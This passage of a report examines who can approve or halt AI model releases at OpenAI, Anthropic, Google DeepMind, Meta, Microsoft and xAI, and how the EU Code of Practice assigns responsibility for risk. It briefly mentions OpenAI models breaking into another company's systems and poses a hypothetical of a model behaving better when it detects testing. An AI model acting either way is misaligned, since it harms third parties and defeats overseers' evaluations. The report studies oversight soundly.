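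OpenAI does not appear to have named a successor for about ten months. It advertised the job in December 2025, with base pay of up to $555,000 a year, and in February 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Scandinaro was apparently still in the post in July (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*).

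The head of safety systems is a separate, broader job that changed hands that month. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would become interim head.

| Post | Holder | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | 2023 to mid-2024 |
| Head of Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Mid-2024 to spring 2025 |
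| Head of Preparedness | No known holder | Spring 2025 to February 2026 |
| Head of Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | From February 2026 |
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | Until 2024 |
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 |
| Head of safety systems | Saachi Jain (interim) | From July 2026 |

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the company had research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle separate risks, but disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists. The spokesperson didn't mention Scandinaro, so it is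 unclear whether the three research leaders also report to him.

### What turnover does to a role

An adviser's influence depends on things a successor has to build up again, such as the chief executive's trust, a memory of past disputes, and colleagues' willingness to bring bad news. An approval right survives turnover better, because a successor has the same formal power on the first day.

The ten-month gap is also evidence of how little formal power the post had. If every release had needed the consent of the Head of Preparedness, the vacancy would have blocked OpenAI's launches until Altman filled the post or named a deputy. OpenAI could leave it empty because the process ran from the advisory group to leadership without it. Others were still doing the work. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the advisory group for two months, according to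 *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Agarwal left too, in July 2026. The group's chair is meant to rotate, so she may have handed over the role well before then. Still, within about a month OpenAI lost the group's former leader, its head of safety systems and its head of ethics, while it was dealing with the most serious incident in its history. It lost people who could have told Altman when an argument had failed before.

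*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the reorganisation also put OpenAI's safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety. This could help them influence a model early in training, when problems are easier to fix. But the vice president also has research targets to meet, much as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer did when its chief science officer held the post. A safety lead who wanted to delay a training run might have to persuade a boss whose own work would suffer from the delay.

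### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

These four companies published the following arrangements in 2025 and may have changed them since.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* assigns decisions to committees. The February 2025 version sets "critical capability levels", which work much like OpenAI's thresholds, and lower alert levels that give early warning. When a model reaches an alert level, staff draw up a response plan for review and approval by a corporate body, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that has reached a critical level can go on general release only after the appropriate body finds the argument for its safety adequate. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

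On paper, these councils are stronger than OpenAI's advisory group, because their approval is a condition of release. But the list of councils begins with "such as", so a reader cannot tell who would decide about a particular model or whether the chief executive could take the decision away from them. The framework doesn't name the councils' members, although Google DeepMind stated elsewhere in 2025 that its co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council.

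Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* assigns release decisions to a leadership team but doesn't identify its members by name or post, so they could be the same executives who want to launch the model. Research and product teams first assess the risk that remains after protections, with reviewers from other disciplines if needed. The leadership team then asks for more tests, requires more protections or approves the release.

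Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies posts only loosely. The executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, "or their delegates", receive the test results and a recommendation. The recommendation must make the case that protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers then make the final decision. As at OpenAI, the right to delegate matters, because a chief legal officer and a manager two levels below would face very different pressure.

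xAI's *Risk Management Framework* provides for "risk owners", each responsible for reducing one risk, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. This avoids the problem of everyone assuming that someone else is handling it. But the owners' task is to reduce the risk, and the framework doesn't make a release depend on their consent.

| Developer | Who holds the role | Power over a release |
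|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A committee, the Safety Advisory Group | Recommends; the chief executive or a designated person decides |
| Google DeepMind | Committees, with several councils given as examples | Decide |
| Meta | An unnamed leadership team | Decides |
| Microsoft | Posts: executive officers or their delegates | Decide |
| xAI | Posts: one risk owner for each risk | Manage the risk; no stated power to block |

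The power to decide on a launch is a check only if the people who hold it are separate from the people who want to launch. Meta's leadership team has more power than OpenAI's advisory group but may provide less scrutiny. The advisory group at least has to form its own view of the evidence and record its reasons.

### How outsiders rate these arrangements

METR's survey of AI companies' safety policies describes what the policies have in common without grading them. The French nonprofit SaferAI scores companies on how well they identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how well they govern the whole process. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

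The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in six areas, including governance and accountability. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D.

Both raters put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of the others, but SaferAI put Meta two points ahead of Google DeepMind, and the Future of Life Institute placed Google DeepMind clearly higher than Meta. SaferAI concentrates on risk management, while the institute also counts factors such as the harm that existing products do and how much a company tells the public. Neither overall score separately measures who can stop a release, so a company could raise its score by improving its threat models even if its safety staff could only advise.

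The scores also depend heavily on what companies publish. When SaferAI released its ratings in July 2025, OpenAI had apparently gone about three months without a Head of Preparedness. A rater working from the framework would have had no reason to notice the vacancy, because the framework doesn't mention the post.

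## Boards and trusts that can stop a release

A board of directors ranks above the chief executive, so a board-level body can overrule or even replace the chief executive, which an officer or adviser cannot do. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of its nonprofit, can halt a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no general power to halt one, but it elects directors who could.

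Directors usually know much less about a model than an officer who works at the company every day. An officer can read the raw test results and ask the testers what worried them. Directors tend to have other jobs and rely on briefings. If the executives who brief them want to launch and leave out an awkward result, the directors may never find out.

A board can also find it hard to use its power over the chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, then brought him back within days after most of the company's employees threatened to leave. Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, is the only director from that board still serving, according to Inside Philanthropy. He also sits on the Safety and Security Committee.

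### How OpenAI's committee became independent

OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after the company began training a new flagship model. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Altman, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the Head of Preparedness. Six of the nine members, including Altman, the chief executive, therefore worked for the company whose safety they were assessing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

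OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee spent its first 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes and recommended, among other changes, that the committee become independent. In September 2024, Altman, Taylor and the employee members left the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee's powers grew from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations and delaying launches.

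OpenAI promised in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would receive reports on models after their release. But OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay a release "along with the full board", and Altman was still a director. It was unclear whether the committee's four members could delay a launch that the rest of the board wanted.

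Three months later, in December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that could have left the committee with no clear authority over the company's models. The committee belonged to the board of the nonprofit that OpenAI had started as, which controlled the for-profit business that built and sold the models. Under the plan, the for-profit would have run itself, and the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that gave money to causes such as health care and education.

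The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities in their states. After about a year of review, they accepted a different plan in October 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a stated public purpose as well as to profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. OpenAI also had to make commitments to both states, several about the committee.

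### The approval right and the power to halt

The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the committee in the nonprofit, so the directors of the for-profit can't abolish it or replace its members. The committee's authority comes from a written decision that the nonprofit's board made on 15 September 2024.

But a committee of one organisation can't simply give orders to the staff of another. The memorandum therefore requires the nonprofit and the for-profit to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the for-profit's actions on safety and security. The right covers model development as well as deployment, so it may extend to training runs.

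An approval right that rests on a contract could be weaker in practice than one built into the company's decision-making. If the for-profit launched a model without the committee's consent, it would break the contract, and the nonprofit could take it to court. But by then the model would already be public, and someone could have used it to do harm.

The word "effective" is also vague. It could mean that OpenAI needs the committee's approval before each major launch, or that the committee can block a launch if it chooses to. If the committee is busy or undecided, the launch has to wait in the first case and goes ahead in the second. The memorandum describes the right as consistent with OpenAI's existing practice, and OpenAI has to give the contract to the Attorney General but not to the public. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell what happens when the committee doesn't make a decision.

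The committee's power to stop a release is much clearer. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured before she issued a Statement of No Objection. One lets the committee require protections, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is below the risk thresholds and OpenAI's own rules would allow the release. The California memorandum has the same term.

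For example, suppose a new chatbot scores low on all three abilities that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, so the chief executive could release it, but early testers become so attached to it that some stop seeing their friends. None of the thresholds covers this, yet the committee could hold the model back until OpenAI changed it. Kolter appears to read his job this broadly. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that he counts the effects of AI on people's mental health among the issues the committee should address.

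The agreements also require the committee and the for-profit's board to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when deciding safety and security issues. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. A director therefore can't properly argue that a halt would cost investors too much, but could argue that a delay would harm humanity by letting a less careful rival take the lead. The committee would have to weigh that argument.

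### The chair's seat

The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the for-profit, so at least one member has no duty to the for-profit's shareholders on any subject. When OpenAI signed the agreements, the other three members sat on both boards.

Keeping Kolter off the for-profit's board could have left him less informed than its directors. To avoid this, the California memorandum lets him attend all of that board's meetings, including committee meetings, as an observer. He also receives the information the board regularly gets, and anything else it gets about safety and security.

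However, this right only gives him the information that the for-profit's directors get. If executives kept a worrying test result from those directors, they would not have to show it to Kolter under this rule either. The committee would have to ask for it, and might not know it existed.

Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties, so that they act for the mission rather than private interests. The for-profit's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers. It is a little odd that an employee of the for-profit helps teach directors to be independent of it, though the outside lawyers may make up for this.

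### Who can enforce the agreements

The California Attorney General can sue OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court if it breaks the memorandum. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the Attorney General's written consent.

Delaware's Attorney General may also be able to intervene, because state law makes her the representative of the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, the Delaware Department of Justice notes, that is "all of humanity". Tyler Whitmer, a litigator, founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring. In *OpenAI*, a November 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that she could sue if the nonprofit's directors failed in their duty to oversee safety at the for-profit.

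Shareholders might also be able to sue on the company's behalf, but according to 80,000 Hours, they would need to own at least 2% of the shares between them. That was worth about $10 billion at the time, based on the nonprofit's 26% stake being worth about $130 billion. Few investors with that much money at stake would go to court to slow down a launch. Whitmer knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a public benefit corporation's mission, but he thought the mission-only rule made success more likely.

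The nonprofit has the quickest remedy because it appoints the for-profit's directors and can remove them. But the two boards have almost the same members, so the directors would mostly be removing themselves.

In California, the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year, and the for-profit's senior staff must be available four times a year. The Safety and Security Committee has no such duty. The office must also get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes, such as a new mission for the for-profit, and it can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review them. A material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority also requires advance notice, but there is no minimum period and no provision for paid experts.

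Taking away the committee's power to halt releases would clearly break the memorandum, but the memorandum would be much harder to enforce if the committee kept that power and never used it. If the members approved a dangerous model after a cursory look, OpenAI would still have followed the approval procedure, and a court would have to decide whether the members had been careless.

### Would part-time directors say no?

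In November 2025, the committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff. Whitmer accepted that it had real power on paper and thought its members made quite a good team, but he worried that they might lack the will and the staff to stop a launch. He was less worried about their access to information, because Kolter could observe the for-profit's board meetings and the other three members sat on that board.

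They could face enormous pressure. Whitmer agreed with the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, that they would need "intestinal fortitude" to hold back a product worth billions of dollars against the wishes of investors such as Microsoft. If a long halt cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the nonprofit's stake would fall by about $13 billion, more than half of the $25 billion it had said it would spend on philanthropy. Members may not weigh shareholders' losses, but they would know that the charity they help run was becoming poorer. Wiblin also believed that D'Angelo's company was a major OpenAI customer.

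Whitmer's second concern was staffing. He thought leaving the work to four volunteers could be a big failure, and Wiblin thought even dozens of technical advisers would not be too many. Four people with other jobs can ask good questions about a summary, but they are unlikely to find flaws it omits.

Under the agreements, the for-profit must provide the nonprofit, free of charge, with the services it reasonably needs, including access to models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore probably ask an OpenAI engineer to run an extra test before a launch. But the engineer's bosses would still decide her pay and promotion, and they might want the launch to go ahead. If the committee had a few staff of its own, they would be better placed to look for bad news.

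Whitmer also wanted OpenAI to publish the September 2024 decision that sets out the committee's powers. Without it, outsiders have to rely on the parts the attorneys general quoted.

Kolter doesn't appear to have replied to Whitmer directly. The closest thing to a reply is his interview with O'Brien, published two days before Whitmer recorded the podcast. Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had, and that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The agreements describe a stronger power, to require delays, though he may have been speaking loosely. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings are confidential.

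There is a reasonable case for confidentiality, since staff may speak more openly if their doubts about a model won't appear in the press, and details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But confidentiality also keeps outsiders from knowing whether the committee forces improvements or approves everything. OpenAI could at least publish how many releases the committee delayed or changed each year, without naming them.

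Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, particularly if the committee could hire staff, but said that the commitments could be "just the words on paper". Kolter had an obvious occasion to explain the committee's work in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. In September, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, described the committee as having the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra. It added that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

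### Paul Christiano and the current members

OpenAI had also promised that within a year of the restructuring, the nonprofit would have a second director who did not sit on the for-profit's board. Whitmer saw the choice of this person as a test of whether OpenAI was serious.

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He will attend the for-profit's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Until 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models.

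His appointment satisfies the Delaware commitment, which requires two directors who are not on the for-profit's board. The California version requires one "current" nonprofit director, in addition to the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. A strict reader could take "current" to mean someone who was already a director in October 2025.

Christiano makes it more likely that someone on the committee will object to a launch. In 2025, Wiblin observed that none of the four members was on record as either very worried about safety or dismissive of it. Christiano is on record as worried. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) puts the risk that rapid progress in AI leads to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable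 level. He gave the figures as a rough expression of his beliefs, not as the output of a model.

He would be one of five members, so he would still need to persuade colleagues to win a majority vote. He also appears to be keeping his government job, which makes him another part-time member. In that job, he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government's testing body will lose his help with the work he knows best.

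The Foundation's announcement does not give the full membership. All four earlier members were still on the nonprofit's board in the version of OpenAI's *Our structure* from mid-2026, so the committee probably now consists of these five people:

| Member | Background | On the for-profit's board? |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon | Observer only |
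| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher and government adviser | Observer only |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes, as of November 2025 |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of US Cyber Command | Yes, as of November 2025 |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes, as of November 2025 |

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from the company's board. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company. Trustees therefore don't lose money if Anthropic delays a model.

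The trust is meant to have five members but had four in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Bernanke; Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, who had just joined.

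The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There's no sign that he went easy on the company as a trustee. But trustees who hope for a senior job at Anthropic have a reason to avoid a fight with its leaders. The company could remove this doubt by promising not to hire trustees for a few years after they leave.

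None of the four trustees is mainly known for work on AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This may matter less than it seems, since the trust's main job is to choose directors, and a former central banker probably knows a lot about how institutions behave under pressure. It is more of a problem when the trustees have to judge a technical argument about a model.

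### How much of the board the trust controls

The trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove a class of directors. Once Anthropic goes public, these directors will make up a majority of the board, according to the company's filing as reported in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

However, the trust can't choose that majority alone. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* breaks down the seven seats:

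- The trust elects three directors directly.
- Other shareholders elect three, and Anthropic's founders will have a majority of those votes.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove this director. The founders are likely to control that committee.

If the trust and the founders disagreed about a release, the trust could expect at most three of the seven votes, and even those would not be certain, because the directors it chooses decide for themselves. The seventh director, whom both sides would have had to accept in advance, would probably cast the deciding vote.

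Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust, which is meant to check them, if they have the employees on their side. If, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three of the seven founders remained in the company that holds their special share, a 450-day transition would begin, after which the share would disappear. Mowshowitz thinks the trust would then run Anthropic.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the trust could hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point. But Kahn also reports that critics say the trust and the founders' shares together leave public investors with little say over the company's strategy. That is partly an advantage for safety, since investors angry about a delayed launch can't vote out the directors the trust elected.

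### What the trust and the board can do about a model

Anthropic's board can overrule the chief executive, including on a release. But according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, its chair is Daniela Amodei, who is also the company's president and the chief executive's sister. The directors have to balance the company's mission against shareholders' returns, and no rule like OpenAI's requires them to consider only the mission when safety is at stake.

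Anthropic must send each Risk Report about its models to both the trust and the board promptly after approving it. It needs their consent only when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision.

Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to call for outside reviews of Risk Reports, on the same conditions as the Responsible Scaling Officer, and its approval of the reviewers has been required, so Anthropic can't pick only friendly ones. This is an improvement for the trustees, who otherwise see mainly what the company sends them, because the reviewers read the full report and can point out what is missing.

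These powers give the trustees better information but do not let them stop a release. If they read a new Risk Report and found the evidence for a model's safety too weak, they could tell the chief executive, who might ignore them. They could also ask the three directors they elected to raise the concern, but those directors would need a fourth vote to force a halt. Replacing the three directors would not add that vote. Customers might already be using the model by then, since Anthropic only has to send the report after approving it.

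### What a company without such a body lacks

Meta's published framework assigns release decisions to a leadership team whose members it doesn't name. Suppose Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each finished a model that passed all the company's tests, but a few researchers suspected that the model behaved better when it detected that it was being tested.

At Meta, the leadership team could approve the release. The board could overrule that decision, as any company's board could. But a director would first have to hear about the suspicion, then persuade the other directors to put it ahead of a profitable launch.

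OpenAI's leaders must brief the board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, on a model's evaluations for major releases. The committee can halt a launch even if the model has passed, and it may not consider the lost revenue. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse to approve a release. If the officer approves it, the trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can act only through the directors.

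The committee and the trust would help only if the researchers' suspicion reached them. If a manager left it out of the briefing as too speculative, Kolter's committee would approve the model on the same evidence as Meta's leadership team. This is the strongest reason for giving such bodies their own staff, or at least direct contact with the people who run the tests.

A committee with strong powers doesn't make a company careful in other ways. Wiblin thought OpenAI's arrangement might constrain it more than anything at Google did, and he was unsure whether Anthropic had an equivalent. But he didn't think OpenAI had shown itself more responsible than Anthropic, and he probably ranked it somewhat behind Google as well.

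## What the EU Code of Practice requires

Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice promise to divide responsibility for severe risks among several people. Under the Code's recommended arrangement, the executive who monitors these risks doesn't run research or product development. The Code doesn't give any of these people the right to approve a release.

### A voluntary way to follow a binding law

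The binding law is the EU's AI Act. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

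Article 55 leaves companies to work out how to organise themselves for this. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is much more specific, with ten commitments that set out how a developer can meet its duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed these experts and published the Code on 10 July 2025. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

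A company can break the Code without breaking the Act, whereas California's SB 53 binds large developers directly. The Code also states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The main benefit of signing is predictability, because the European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

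Companies can also sign some chapters and not others. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, and added that xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list doesn't show which of the 21 signed that chapter, because companies that neither build nor plan to build models with systemic risk may leave it out, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The signatories therefore fall into three groups:

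- xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter and neither of the others.
- Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code and make models that the drafters gave as examples of those the chapter covers.
- Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and 13 others have signed the Code, but whether they signed this chapter depends on the models they build or plan to build.

Meta is not on the list of signatories. If it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has to demonstrate compliance to the Commission in some other way. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

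### Four responsibilities

Under Commitment 8, signatories promise to define responsibilities at every level of the company (Measure 8.1), give the people who hold them appropriate resources (Measure 8.2) and promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3).

Measure 8.1 of the Code defines four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising the company's whole process for assessing and reducing risk. Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and tracking how well the process works. Assurance means giving the board, or a similar independent body, good grounds to believe the process is adequate.

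Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives much better advice on growing viruses than expected. The head of research owns the risk, so she has to reduce it, perhaps by filtering the model's answers. The chief risk officer helps her choose tests and assesses whether the filter works. An auditor examines whether the company followed its process and whether the process could have revealed the problem sooner. A board committee hears from all three and asks what will change.

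The Code assigns these responsibilities across five levels. The top two are the two functions of what EU rules call the management body, a company's top decision-makers. In its supervisory function, the management body oversees the executives, and in its executive function, it runs the business. Some countries give these functions to separate boards, while at an American company they correspond roughly to the non-executive directors and the senior executives. An independent council or board can fill the supervisory role, which helps companies with unusual structures, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The three lower levels are the operational teams and, "if available", internal and external auditors.

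The Code then describes one arrangement in detail, with lighter terms for small and medium-sized firms and for the slightly larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps:

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the detailed arrangement | Lighter terms for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory body, such as a risk committee, or one or more independent councils or boards | One member of the supervisory body can have the main responsibility |
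| Ownership | Executives who run research or product, with managers below them responsible for parts of it | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product | At least one executive with this task |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit, a sub-committee or similar, with an audit team and, as appropriate, outside help | The supervisory body reviews the process from time to time |

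A signatory that adopts the whole arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. A signatory can choose a different arrangement if it clearly defines the four responsibilities and allocates them in a way that suits its structure. It then loses the presumption and may have to defend its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act for these models.

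The presumption covers only Measure 8.1. A company with a perfect organisation chart could still break Article 55 by testing its models badly.

### The separation rule

Under the Code's detailed arrangement, the executive responsible for support and monitoring "must not also be responsible for" business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development.

The Code makes the head of research responsible for managing the risk from a new model, because her teams create that risk and know best how to reduce it. If she has promised the model by a deadline, she has a reason to interpret ambiguous test results as reassuring. An executive who has not promised the model must therefore monitor how she manages the risk.

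The rule separates the two jobs, but the monitor can still report to a chief executive who wants the launch, or own shares that would rise in value after it. The rule also gives the monitor no power to stop a release.

The lighter terms for smaller firms don't repeat the rule, so a startup could probably let a founder who runs research also monitor the risks, though a strict reader might argue that the rule still applies. A company with 30 employees may not have a senior person to spare for a separate monitoring role. But a small company with enough computing power can train a dangerous model, and its founder would be under at least as much pressure to release it as the leaders of a larger company.

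### The three lines of defence

This structure resembles the "three lines of defence", a model that many companies use to manage risk:

- The first line is the people who run the business. They take risks in their daily work, so they have to manage them.
- The second line is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise the first line, set standards and challenge its decisions.
- The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board.

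In the Code's terms, ownership is the first line of defence, support and monitoring the second, and assurance the third. The board or committee responsible for oversight sits above all three.

Each line has a different task, so an auditor can't easily assume that the chief risk officer has already done the audit. But if the tests can't reveal a flaw, the head of research and the chief risk officer will both miss it. The auditor will catch it only by asking whether the tests are adequate, which takes technical knowledge that few auditors have.

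The second line can also end up doing the first line's work. A risk officer who designs a filter for dangerous answers will later find it awkward to report that the filter doesn't work. An officer who approves a release has the same problem when monitoring the model for signs that the approval was a mistake. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) does both kinds of work.

### Mapping Anthropic's roles onto the Code

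One way to map Anthropic's published roles onto the four responsibilities is as follows. Anthropic may have described its arrangement to the AI Office differently.

| Responsibility | Who might hold it at Anthropic | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Fairly well: both receive the Risk Reports, and the trust is independent of management |
| Ownership | The chief science officer and the executives who run product | Well: the Code's own examples are a head of research and a head of product |
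| Support and monitoring | The RSO | Well by duties, but badly if the officer also runs research |
| Assurance | The outside organisation that reviews compliance about once a year | Partly: the Code also expects someone responsible for assurance, with an internal audit function or equivalent |

Under Anthropic's policy, reports go to the whole board, while the Code mentions a specific committee or an independent body for oversight. The trust could count as the independent body, although it usually learns of decisions only after they are made.

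The difficult case is support and monitoring, because Jared Kaplan was apparently still both RSO and chief science officer in April 2026. A chief science officer is very close to the Code's example of a head of research, so on a plain reading Anthropic would lose the presumption if it put him in charge of monitoring.

Anthropic could reply that the rule depends on a person's responsibilities rather than their job title. If other executives run the teams that train Claude and the chief science officer mostly advises them, he might fall outside the rule. Outsiders can't easily check how these responsibilities are divided, but the AI Office could ask.

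The other argument is that Anthropic doesn't need the presumption because its arrangement suits its structure. Other people, including the chief executive and the trustees, also see the Risk Reports. This argument is weaker because the chief executive has the same conflict of interest as the chief science officer, and the trustees don't follow the company's work from day to day.

The simplest solution would be for Anthropic to give the monitoring to another executive, such as a general counsel or chief compliance officer, and let Kaplan remain the RSO. That would probably satisfy the Code, which requires "at least one" suitable executive. But a leader of research would still have the right to approve releases, because the separation rule covers monitoring and not release decisions. Appointing an RSO with no research job would solve both problems, though it might mean losing a co-founder's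 influence.

OpenAI has a similar problem, even though its Safety and Security Committee fits the oversight role better than anything at Anthropic. The separation rule would exclude OpenAI's vice president of research and safety from the monitoring role, and a head of safety who reports to the vice president would hardly be independent of research. The chief compliance officer would be easier to defend as the choice, if given enough technical staff.

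### Resources and risk culture

Under Measure 8.2 of the Code, the management body must oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk have appropriate resources, including staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

Computing power is easy to overlook. Testers may have to run a model thousands of times to find out what it can do at its best, on chips that the research teams could otherwise use to train the next one. If the head of research controls the chips, the chief risk officer may have to request computing power from the person whose work is being checked. Access to information matters for the same reason.

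The Code sets no minimum for any of the four, so "appropriate" leaves as much room for argument as "sufficient" does in Anthropic's policy.

Measure 8.3 asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible take a "reasoned and balanced approach". The Code gives seven examples of what this could look like:

1. Leaders explain the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
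2. Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk.
3. Pay and other incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks have enough independence to do it without bias.
4. Anonymous surveys show that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it.
5. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports.
6. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower protection policy every year.
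7. The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

These are indicators, so a company that never surveys its staff does not automatically fail. The third indicator is the most relevant to named safety roles because it could cover cases the separation rule misses. A chief risk officer whose bonus depends on launch dates would comply with the letter of Measure 8.1 but would be poorly placed to give an unbiased assessment.

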